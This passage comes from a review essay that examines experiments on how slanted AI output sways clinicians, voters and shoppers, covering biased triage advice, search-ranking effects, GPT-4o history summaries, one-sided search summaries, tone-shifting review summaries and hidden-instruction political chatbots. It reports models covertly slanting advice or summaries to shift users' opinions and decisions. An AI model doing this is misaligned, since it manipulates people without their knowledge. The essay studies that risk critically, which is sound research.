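| Clinicians: African-American compared with white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Laypeople: African-American compared with white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Laypeople: Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

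Only the four ratios for biased instructions differ reliably from 1. Participants without AI showed no measurable bias against African-American or Muslim men, although Adam and colleagues caution that stating a man's race or religion outright may not trigger prejudice the way a name, an accent or a photograph would. Both clinicians and laypeople became more likely to call the police for men in these groups when given biased instructions, but not when given biased flags.

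The figures for race among clinicians are not decisive, because the confidence intervals for the instruction (1.06 to 2.25) and the flag (0.76 to 1.65) overlap widely. The stronger evidence is how closely participants followed the model. When the biased model instructed clinicians to call the police, their odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as when it did not. When it only raised a flag, the ratio was 0.87, which is no reliable effect. For laypeople the ratios were 3.82 and 0.99, and the confidence intervals for the instruction and flag ratios do not come close to overlapping.

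Softer wording also weakened good advice. An instruction from the fair model multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by 1.57. Laypeople followed the fair model's instructions (2.87) but did not respond reliably to its flags (1.18). They largely ignored both models' flags, so they weren't telling the biased model from the fair one. Clinicians came closer to telling them apart, because they followed the fair model's flags to some extent and disregarded the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, the clinicians were reacting to how often it raised a flag, and may not have recognised whom it was singling out.

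The bias would have been very hard for participants to recognise. Each saw eight different emergencies, and no single recommendation showed that the model would have answered differently about a white man. Detecting the bias requires comparing many recommendations, or running the same call twice with a different description of the person. The experiment recorded participants' decisions but not whether they noticed the bias, so its results are consistent with nobody having detected it.

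The two conditions also differed in two ways besides tone, either of which could have made the instructions harder to ignore. An instruction named an action, while a flag left the participant to work out what the risk implied. Instructions also appeared on every call, whereas the flag condition displayed nothing when the model detected no risk. The distinction between these two differences may not matter much in practice, since a designer who replaced instructions with flags would probably change both.

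An assistant may still sway a user's decision if it only describes the facts and leaves the decision to the user. The participants could read the whole call summary, to which the flag added one sentence, but a patient who asks an assistant to summarise a drug trial usually sees only the assistant's description. Deleting the sentence "You should take this drug" from the favourable summary would not change which facts the assistant had selected.

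Summaries can affect clinicians' decisions without recommending anything. In an experiment described in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), AI agents turned medical cases into conversations between doctor and patient, which a language model then summarised. Clinicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, should come to a clinic or needed further resources. Changes of format such as these summaries shifted the clinicians' decisions, but not those of language models given the same material. The researchers warn that the new formats may hide some clinical information or make it less prominent, so the clinicians may have been responding sensibly to what they were given.

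### Explanations, lists and the order of diagnoses

Giving reasons with a recommendation might help doctors check it rather than defer to it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought, meaning a step-by-step account of how the model reached one diagnosis.

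| Format of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% (first entry) | 63–80% (first entry) | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges in the third column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians catch its errors. That is plausible in comparison with the list, but the table gives little support for it in comparison with the single diagnosis, because radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the gain must come from GPT-4's greater accuracy, since it was right in about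 one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning kept an advantage after the researchers adjusted for the model's correctness, but had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

The list result is more troubling because doctors routinely use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, yet the radiologists mostly adopted the first entry when it was wrong. In three of the seven cases where it was wrong, the right diagnosis was lower on the list. This suggests that order alone can steer an expert, although the model made errors on different cases in each format, and some of those cases may have been more misleading than others.

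As an explanation, Spitzer and colleagues cite research on fault trees, which are diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a failure. People tend to treat such a diagram as complete, especially when it has more branches. A radiologist given five diagnoses may therefore be less likely to think of a sixth. Similarly, a user given five arguments for and against a purchase could be less likely to think of others, even if the assistant omitted the most important one.

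The radiologists rated all three kinds of advice as about equally helpful, even though one format led them to accept wrong diagnoses more than twice as often as the others did.

Visual explanations of an AI's prediction may add little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with its prediction, and finally with a map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was small enough to be due to chance.

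The timing of advice may also matter. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, compared participants' readings before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. That loss is much smaller than in the mammogram experiment, perhaps because participants had already committed to an answer, although the tasks are too different for a firm comparison. Advice that comes later may also help less when it is right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians received them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly improved it afterwards.

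### From simulated cases to the clinic

The largest study outside the laboratory found no sign that doctors were copying an AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, with or without staff support, or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot took each patient's history and wrote the specialist a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes for patients who had not used it.

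Tao and colleagues tested for automation bias by checking whether a statistical classifier could tell from a doctor's notes which patients had used the chatbot. It did little better than guessing, with an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect (p = 0.81). They also compared histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans separately and found no significant differences. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's content.

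That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The chatbot's reports matched the doctors' notes on 66.7% of diagnoses and 70.7% of test orders, and contradicted them in fewer than 6% of cases. In the rest, the doctor had written nothing to compare. If the chatbot mostly proposes what specialists would have written anyway, those who copy it and those who ignore it will produce similar notes. Automation bias would show up mainly where the chatbot was wrong, and a comparison of all the notes could easily miss a few such cases. Most of the specialists found the suggestions useful. Of the 72 who rated the chatbot as useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

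Doctors also follow wrong automated advice about real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The acceptance rate is well below those in the mammogram experiment, but it comes from ordinary care.

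Simulations and practice differ in how often the advice is wrong. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, which Sánchez considers far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. At that rate, the inexperienced radiologists would average about 62% correct. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and each wrong one lowered accuracy by the same amount, they would average about 77%. But a rare error may be more likely to get through, because people check less after a long run without trouble, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's account of the flight experiments. Simulations with many errors could therefore overstate the total harm while understating the chance that a doctor accepts any particular mistake.

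AI support can do more good than harm. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Some of them may well have followed wrong suggestions, but overall the system helped them find more cancers.

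Other differences between simulation and practice could make doctors more or less likely to catch bad advice in practice. Participants may be careless because misdiagnosing a written case harms nobody. A doctor in practice can also examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague. But a doctor in a busy clinic may have three minutes for a patient, whereas the physicians in the first Pakistani trial had more than twelve minutes for each case and no patients waiting. Most of the models in these experiments are several generations old, and newer ones probably make fewer of the crude errors that a doctor would catch.

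Researchers can't ethically plant errors in the advice they give doctors about real patients. They could instead adapt the design of Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation by having an assistant produce advice for every patient and randomly withholding it from some doctors. When the assistant turned out to be wrong, they could check whether doctors who had seen its advice made the same mistake more often than doctors who hadn't.

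## Search rankings and accurate summaries that lean

To measure how much a slanted presentation influences a vote or a purchase, researchers give people different versions of the same material and compare what each group chooses. They rely on this comparison because such choices, unlike diagnoses, have no correct answer. The best-known experiments of this kind are older than today's chatbots and changed only the order of search results.

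### The order of search results

The psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five of these experiments in 2015, and Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in written testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee. Each of the first three had 102 participants from one American city. Participants read short descriptions of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, two candidates from a past Australian election, and chose between them. They then researched the candidates on a mock search engine and chose again.

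All participants could open the same 30 web pages. One group's list ran from the pages most favourable to Gillard to those most favourable to Abbott, and a second group's list ran in the reverse order. The control group's list alternated between pages favouring each candidate. The second and third experiments disguised the biased order by moving a page that favoured the other candidate up to fourth or third place. The fourth experiment repeated the third online with people from all 50 states, and the fifth took place in India during the 2014 general election.

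| Experiment | Participants | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | Showed awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Undisguised order | 102 | 48.4% | 25% |
| 2. Fourth result swapped | 102 | 63.3% | 15% |
| 3. Third result swapped | 102 | 36.7% | 0% |
| 4. Third result swapped, whole US | 2,100 | 37.1% | 8.6% |
| 5. Indian election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 0.5% |

The researchers counted participants as aware of the bias only if they ticked a box to say that something about the rankings had bothered them and then wrote a comment suggesting they had seen the bias. The comment did not have to name the favoured candidate, so the measure doesn't show whether participants could tell which way the rankings leaned. It also misses anyone who noticed that the first page was full of praise for Gillard but wasn't bothered by it. The percentages cover only people who had a biased list, so they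 are hit rates with no false-alarm rate to compare them with.

Epstein and Robertson added up the votes for the favoured candidate in all the biased groups and reported the percentage increase after searching. In the fourth experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people with biased lists chose the favoured candidate before searching and 961 afterwards, an increase of 37.1%. Zweig objects in *Watching the watchers* that this measure adds together the effects of opposite manipulations, although a search engine can favour only one candidate at a time. When the candidates were Gillard and Abbott, 70% of participants chose Gillard after searching if the order favoured her, 54% if the results alternated and 33% if the order favoured Abbott. The two biased groups were 37 points apart, but compared with alternating results, a biased order gained Gillard 16 points or Abbott 21.

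These are still large effects, but the participants had little reason to care about an old Australian election and rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.9 out of 10. In India, where average familiarity with the three main candidates ranged from 7.7 to 8.5, only 77 more people out of 2,150 chose the favoured candidate after searching. Zweig puts the effect there at 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate. Even this estimate is uncertain because the experiment had no control group.

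Zweig also criticises two figures that often appear in the press. The claim that biased rankings can shift "20% or more" of undecided voters relies on leaving out 56 Indian participants who reacted against the favoured candidate. Excluding them raises the increase from 10.6% to 19.8%. Epstein and Robertson justified this by arguing that a search engine would probably not show biased rankings to such people. The claim that some groups shift by as much as 80% comes from moderate Republicans in the American experiment, one of many overlapping groups the researchers examined. With enough groups, some will have extreme results by chance.

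She accepts that the effect exists but disputes its size. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication by Epstein's group, cites 15 works as partial or full replications.

### People who noticed the order, and people who received an alert

Noticing the bias did not stop people from following it. In the American experiment, votes for the favoured candidate rose by 45.0% among the 120 people who showed awareness and by 36.3% among the other 1,280. The aware group clearly shifted, but the confidence intervals overlap (32.4 to 57.6 and 32.6 to 40.1), so the experiment doesn't establish that it shifted more than the others.

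Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested whether alerts would help. They used the same design with 3,600 people and the 2015 British election, in which David Cameron faced Ed Miliband. A third saw no alert, a third saw a banner saying that the current page of rankings was biased towards a named candidate, and the rest saw the banner and a mark beside each result showing which candidate it favoured. In both alert conditions, people with alternating results instead saw a banner saying that their page did not appear to be biased.

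| | No alert | Banner | Banner and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Participants who showed awareness | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Increase among those who showed awareness | 67.9% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| Increase among the others | 36.8% | 23.6% | 13.3% |

The fuller alert cut the effect by almost two-thirds, perhaps partly because it changed what people read. Participants could see the marks switch from one candidate to the other at the 16th result, and they opened more pages in the lower half of the list. The alert therefore pointed them to the contrary evidence as well as making them suspicious. Epstein and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ludolph and colleagues on vaccination searches, in which generic warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless clear factual information accompanied them.

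The awareness figures in the table are surprisingly low. Even with a banner that named the favoured candidate, only about a fifth of participants counted as aware. Some of the others may have overlooked the banner, but many must have noticed it, because the alerts also reduced the shift among people who did not count as aware, from 36.8% to 13.3%. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives a lower bound. It counts only people who volunteered a complaint in suitable words, since the researchers avoided asking directly about bias for fear of suggesting it. The same caution applies to the 2015 experiments, including the one in which nobody showed awareness. The 2017 paper calls the influence "undetectable", which is a stronger claim than this measure supports.

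The most puzzling result is that without an alert, votes for the favoured candidate rose almost twice as much among people who noticed the bias as among the rest, a difference too large to put down to chance. Epstein and Robertson had earlier suggested that people trust search rankings so much that they take a visible bias as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better. A less dramatic explanation may be that people who searched more thoroughly had more chances both to notice the bias and to be persuaded by the pages. Those who noticed it did click more on lower-ranked results.

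The way the researchers calculated the increase may also exaggerate the difference. Suppose that 30 of 100 aware people and 50 of 100 unaware people prefer the favoured candidate at the start, and that 15 people in each group switch to that candidate. The increase is 50% in the aware group and 30% in the unaware group, although the same number of people switched. The aware group could plausibly start lower, since people who oppose a candidate may be quicker to spot a bias in that candidate's favour. The results show that many people who noticed the bias on their own followed it anyway, but not that noticing makes people easier to persuade.

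Only alternating the results eliminated the effect. Alternation removes the bias, so nobody has to detect it, but like the alerts, it requires someone to decide which pages favour which candidate. In this experiment, four independent raters had scored every page, and the researchers kept the 15 that most strongly favoured each candidate. To alternate the facts in a summary of a drug trial, a designer would first have to decide which facts count for the drug and which count against it, and many questions have more than two sides.

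Search engine users can scroll down to find the other side, but an assistant usually gives one answer instead of a list. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied single answers in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, which describes three experiments with 1,736 Americans who received an answer in a box above the search results or from a voice assistant. They call the effect a powerful new form of influence. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can cause increasingly large shifts, which is a concern for people who consult the same assistant every day.

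### Historical accounts from Wikipedia and GPT-4o

The researchers in the ranking experiments built the bias themselves, but a language model's default output can also have a slant that nobody asked for in the prompt, called latent bias. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of latent bias with that of a slant they had requested.

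In a preregistered experiment, 1,912 Americans each read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and the others read one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions from survey data to adopt. All the versions were factually accurate.

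After each summary, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
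| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences from Wikipedia are statistically significant but small. An effect size of 0.14 means that the average reader of the default summaries was more liberal than about 56% of Wikipedia readers, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. This overstates the shift, since both averages lie about halfway between the scale's points for "moderate" and "somewhat liberal". The more notable result is that the default summaries had about half the effect of summaries that the researchers had deliberately made liberal.

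The evidence on the default summaries is weaker when participants are divided by ideology. Among liberals, moderates and conservatives alike, people who read the summaries did not differ reliably from those who read Wikipedia, and a further statistical analysis gave moderate support for no effect in any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a result that is just significant overall and absent in every group needs to be replicated. The summaries written with a requested slant provide firmer evidence. Readers of the liberal and conservative versions ended up about 0.3 points apart, and because GPT-4o wrote both, differences between its style and Wikipedia's cannot explain the gap.

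Wikipedia is also only a point of comparison, because its editors select facts too. A reader who thinks they lean left or right will interpret the 0.10 difference accordingly. In supplementary tests, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give liberal-framed accounts of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, even without the instruction to act as a historian. They needed many outputs to find this tendency, more than one reader would compare. GPT-4o is now an old model, and others may lean differently.

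The results by ideology are ambiguous evidence of whether readers detected the slant. Conservatives who read the liberal summaries became more liberal by 0.19 points, about as much as liberals (0.21) and moderates (0.18). Readers who recognised a slant against their own views might be expected to discount it, but there is no sign that the conservatives did. The conservative summaries reliably moved only conservatives. Liberals may have noticed the slant and resisted it, or they may have held firmer views on strikes and ethnic studies. Shu and colleagues suggest that instructions to write conservatively may instead have conflicted with the model's own leanings and produced less persuasive text.

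The experiment measured opinions but none of the three levels of detection, and a shift in opinion does not show that readers were unaware of the slant. Some may have noticed the slant and agreed with it, or noticed it and been swayed anyway, as the aware participants were in the search experiments. The researchers could have used the same design to test detection by asking after each summary whether it favoured a side, and which one. The answers would have measured noticing and naming, and those from readers of the Wikipedia summaries could have supplied a false-alarm rate, if one accepts those summaries as fair.

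### One-sided summaries above balanced search results

Readers of the historical summaries had no second account to check. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) placed a one-sided summary on the same page as the evidence against it. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results in random order, four emphasising benefits, four emphasising harms and four neutral.

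For about four-fifths of participants, the page also contained an AI summary of roughly 100 words, at the top or in the middle. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to write it using only the 12 results and to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The control group saw the results without a summary, so it had the same information.

Participants then rated, on six-point scales, their attitude to the product or practice, their intention to use it and their support for related policies. Summaries of benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.38 points (d = 0.25), and summaries of harms made them less favourable by 0.40 (d = 0.27). Summaries of harms also lowered intentions by 0.35 points and shifted policy support by 0.34. Summaries of benefits had no reliable effect on intentions or policy support, although Xu and colleagues say generally that the summaries influenced all three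 outcomes.

Where a summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether it appeared. Harm summaries lowered attitudes by a further 0.26 points when they were at the top of the page instead of the middle. The corresponding difference for benefit summaries could be due to chance, and position had no reliable effect on intentions or policy views.

Each extra point of familiarity with the topic reduced the effect of the benefit summaries on attitudes by about 0.19 points, but familiarity did not reliably weaken the effect of the harm summaries. People who trusted AI more moved further in attitudes and intentions after reading about benefits, and further in intentions and policy views after reading about harms. However, participants rated their familiarity and trust after they had seen the page, so being persuaded by the summary might have led some of them to report more trust in AI.

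This experiment is closer to automation bias than the one with historical summaries, because the contrary evidence was a few lines away, much as the gauges were next to the aid in the flight simulations. Participants with a summary spent about as long on the page as those without one, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence of equal attention. But a page with a summary has more text to read, so participants may have spent less time on the results. They could also have read everything and given the summary extra weight, and total reading time can't separate these explanations.

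Some participants, whom the researchers debriefed, had read claims that were false as well as one-sided, so not all of the influence came from framing in the strict sense. Selecting among true statements may have a smaller effect than these figures suggest.

Participants' ratings of the summaries show little sign of suspicion. They found harm summaries slightly more useful than benefit summaries, perhaps because a warning seems more candid than praise. But neither a summary's direction nor its position changed how much they trusted it or whether they wanted to keep the feature. Readers may have trusted opposite accounts of the same evidence about equally because nobody noticed the slant, or because equal numbers noticed it in both versions. The experiment had no balanced summary for comparison, so it can't show whether readers would have trusted a fair one more.

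Xu and colleagues came close to measuring whether participants noticed the slant. They asked participants whether the page had contained an AI summary and whether they had read it, but not whether the summary emphasised benefits or harms. Experimenters often include such a question, called a manipulation check, to test whether participants perceived what the researchers had varied. Xu and colleagues considered it unnecessary because they had written the summaries in advance to a fixed brief and verified the slant themselves. Judging by the statistics for the usefulness ratings, about 1,200 of the 1,608 people shown a summary remembered reading it. The other quarter could hardly have reported a slant in it, even if it had affected them.

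### Summaries that change the tone of a review

The experiments on history and health show that a one-sided summary can influence readers, but not how often assistants produce one. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured the frequency of one simple kind of slant. They had language models summarise product reviews from Amazon and news interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 26.42% of cases.

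That figure is an average over six models and two kinds of text. Individual rates range from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B on reviews to 45.9% for Qwen3 4B on interviews. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covered four of the models and reported 21.86%. Most of the models were small and none was among the strongest available even in 2025, so the average is weak evidence about current assistants.

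Some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the customer's star rating on 92% of a test set of 500 reviews. If it made independent errors 8% of the time on both source and summary, errors alone could produce different labels for up to about 15% of pairs, close to the lowest rates in the study. The true figure is probably smaller because the errors are probably not independent: a source that is hard to classify tends to have a summary that is too. Even so, the lower rates seem to need checking by human readers.

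The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. In the earlier version, the rate was 6% to 7% for three of the four models and 21% for the fourth. Only about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive.

The summaries also gave extra weight to the beginning of a text. The researchers divided each source into thirds and measured how closely the summary matched each part. In 10.12% of cases, the summary matched the first third more closely than the middle by more than a set margin. If a review starts with praise and ends with a complaint, such a summary could leave out the complaint and still contain nothing false.

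In peer review, one reviewer questioned whether all these changes count as bias, arguing that choosing what to emphasise can be reasonable editorial judgement and that nobody can tell whether the models do worse than human summarisers without comparing them. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a customer review should keep the customer's judgement, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The editor found this argument plausible for reviews but not for interviews, because if every part were equally valid, "there would be no point in summarization". A summary that turns a negative review positive is clearly faulty, but one that changes the emphasis of a long interview may not be.

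The researchers added a test of purchasing decisions after the same reviewer objected that they had not shown any effect on people. UC San Diego's press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary than after reading the original review, and the paper's abstract uses the same wording. The underlying figures are 84% for the summary and 52% for the review, a difference of 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.

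The researchers deliberately showed the 70 participants summaries with extreme changes, in which a neutral or negative review had become positive. In the earlier version of the paper, only about 4% of review summaries changed a review in that direction. The two headline figures therefore can't be combined to show that a quarter of AI summaries make people much more willing to buy. Most of that quarter changed the review in other ways, and the experiment did not test whether the more common shift from positive to neutral makes people less willing to buy.

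Other features of the test make the 32-point gap hard to interpret. The comparison was between original reviews and altered summaries, so part of the gap could come from reading a short, fluent text instead of a long customer review. Including summaries that kept the original tone would have separated this effect from that of the changed tone. The reported statistics also imply that the analysis treated several hundred choices by 70 people as independent, which exaggerates its precision. The gap is large enough that it would probably hold up under a stricter analysis, and participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading the altered summary.

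The size of the effect is less surprising given that a positive summary of a negative review misrepresents the customer's verdict, even if each sentence in it can be traced to the review. The historical summaries, which kept to the facts but changed their emphasis, moved opinions by a fraction of a point.

In the purchase test, participants chose between two manufacturers of products such as water filters and electric kettles without being told which review had a reframed summary, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*. The test recorded choices and prices, which measure influence but none of the three levels of detection.

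## Biased writing suggestions, political chatbots and warnings

Besides writing summaries, an AI assistant can supply words and arguments while its user is writing or chatting, through autocomplete or chatbot replies. Several experiments on these uses asked people whether they had noticed a slant, and two tested whether a warning helps. Most of the summary experiments did not ask whether people had noticed a slant.

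### Autocomplete that argued for one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever they paused, a suggestion appeared after their last word, and they could accept it one word at a time by pressing tab.

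Participants who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants' opinions shifted less than their writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided (d = 0.22).

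The researchers also asked whether the suggestions had been "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of participants who shared the assistant's view said no, compared with 30% of those who held the opposite view. The assistant had the same kind of instructions in both cases, so people seem to have judged its balance partly by whether they agreed with it. Users who already agree with the assistant are therefore the least likely to notice a slant.

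These percentages probably understate how many participants noticed the bias, because the question combined two qualities, and someone who found the suggestions sensible but one-sided could reasonably have answered yes. Some of the suggestions were also balanced. Independent judges found that 86% of the assistant's complete sentences supported the intended view, but only 62% of its continuations of sentences that participants had started did. The experiment also had no fair assistant for comparison, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

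About 34% of participants who shared the assistant's view, and 20% of those who opposed it, agreed that the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of its influence. That may be true, but the figures don't establish it, because a rise from 35% to 45% requires only 10 people in 100 to have changed their answer, and more than 10 in 100 reported some influence.

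In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, and another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a fixed list before writing. Everyone then answered questions about testing mixed with unrelated ones, which helped hide the study's purpose.

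In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued, "the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment".

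People who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote unaided. This is about twice the effect of the deliberately liberal historical summaries that Shu and colleagues tested, although the suggestions argued openly for a position and the summaries did not. The second experiment gives firmer evidence that individuals changed their opinions, because the researchers had also surveyed participants weeks before the writing task. Participants who saw the suggestions had since moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group had not changed.

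The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the fixed list, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift. Participants may have skimmed the list, whereas the suggestions appeared where they were already looking.

Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. These participants chose not to accept any, so they may have already differed from the rest. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same happened in the first experiment, those who accepted none would have started further from the assistant's position, which would tend to hide a shift rather than produce a false one.

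Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments can't identify the psychological mechanism, and named three candidates. People may adjust their stated opinion to fit what they wrote, they may infer their opinion from it, or the suggested viewpoint may come to mind more easily afterwards. The third explanation best fits people who accepted no suggestions, because it only requires them to have read the suggestions. The other two could still apply if those people put a suggested idea into their own words.

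Roughly three-quarters of participants with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Yet the slant was easy to see. A suggestion that the death penalty violates the constitution takes a side, and most participants could presumably have named that side if asked. They may not have considered this a lack of balance because they were using the assistant to finish an argument, not to survey the question.

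### Chatbots with a hidden political instruction

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked about bias more directly in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats use a GPT-3.5 chatbot. For some participants, a hidden instruction made the chatbot answer as a liberal or a conservative. The rest used it without such an instruction.

In one task, participants learned about two obscure political topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, an American environmental law. They mostly used the chatbot like a search engine, and in 81% of first messages they asked only what the topic was. In the other task, participants played a mayor who had to divide leftover money among public safety, education, welfare and services for veterans. They submitted a first division to the chatbot, discussed its feedback and then made a final decision.

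Participants often moved towards the chatbot's side even when it was not their own party's. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot took 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot took 6.6 points away from public safety and gave 5.0 more to education. But on topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral one also moved members of both parties towards the liberal position.

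At the end, the researchers asked whether the AI models had been "biased in any way". Among participants with a biased chatbot, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". This measures only whether they noticed a bias, since someone who thought the conservative chatbot favoured liberals would also have counted as correct.

The 54% is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. If 20% of people with the neutral chatbot also called it biased, the sensitivity score d′ would be about 0.94. If 50% did, it would be about 0.10, barely better than guessing. The researchers also asked the neutral group this question, but their analysis of detection included everyone in that group regardless of their answer.

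Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the bias influenced participants who noticed it and those who did not. This agrees with the search experiments, in which people who noticed a biased ranking still followed it. The evidence is weak, though, because only about 50 people in each party noticed the bias, and the researchers say the sample may have been too small. Participants also answered the question about bias after both tasks, so some may have recognised it only in hindsight.

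The method of analysis could also have hidden a difference. The paper describes adding detection to the statistical model as a control variable. The liberal and conservative chatbots pushed people in opposite directions, so if noticing had weakened both effects equally, the two changes could have cancelled out in an analysis that looked only at the overall difference between people who noticed and people who did not.

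Fisher and colleagues recommend teaching people about AI, because participants who said they knew more about it than most seemed less susceptible. Their evidence is thin, since the difference was clearly significant only for Democrats on topics that conservatives support, and the researchers call the result hypothesis-generating. People who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI may also differ from others in education, confidence or interest in politics.

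In the budget conversations, the biased chatbots differed from the neutral one in which aspects of the problem they emphasised. The conservative chatbot talked about "the safety of our citizens" and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about investing in education and welfare for a more equitable society. Fisher and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in each conversation, such as appeals to authority and repetition, and found no significant difference between the three chatbots.

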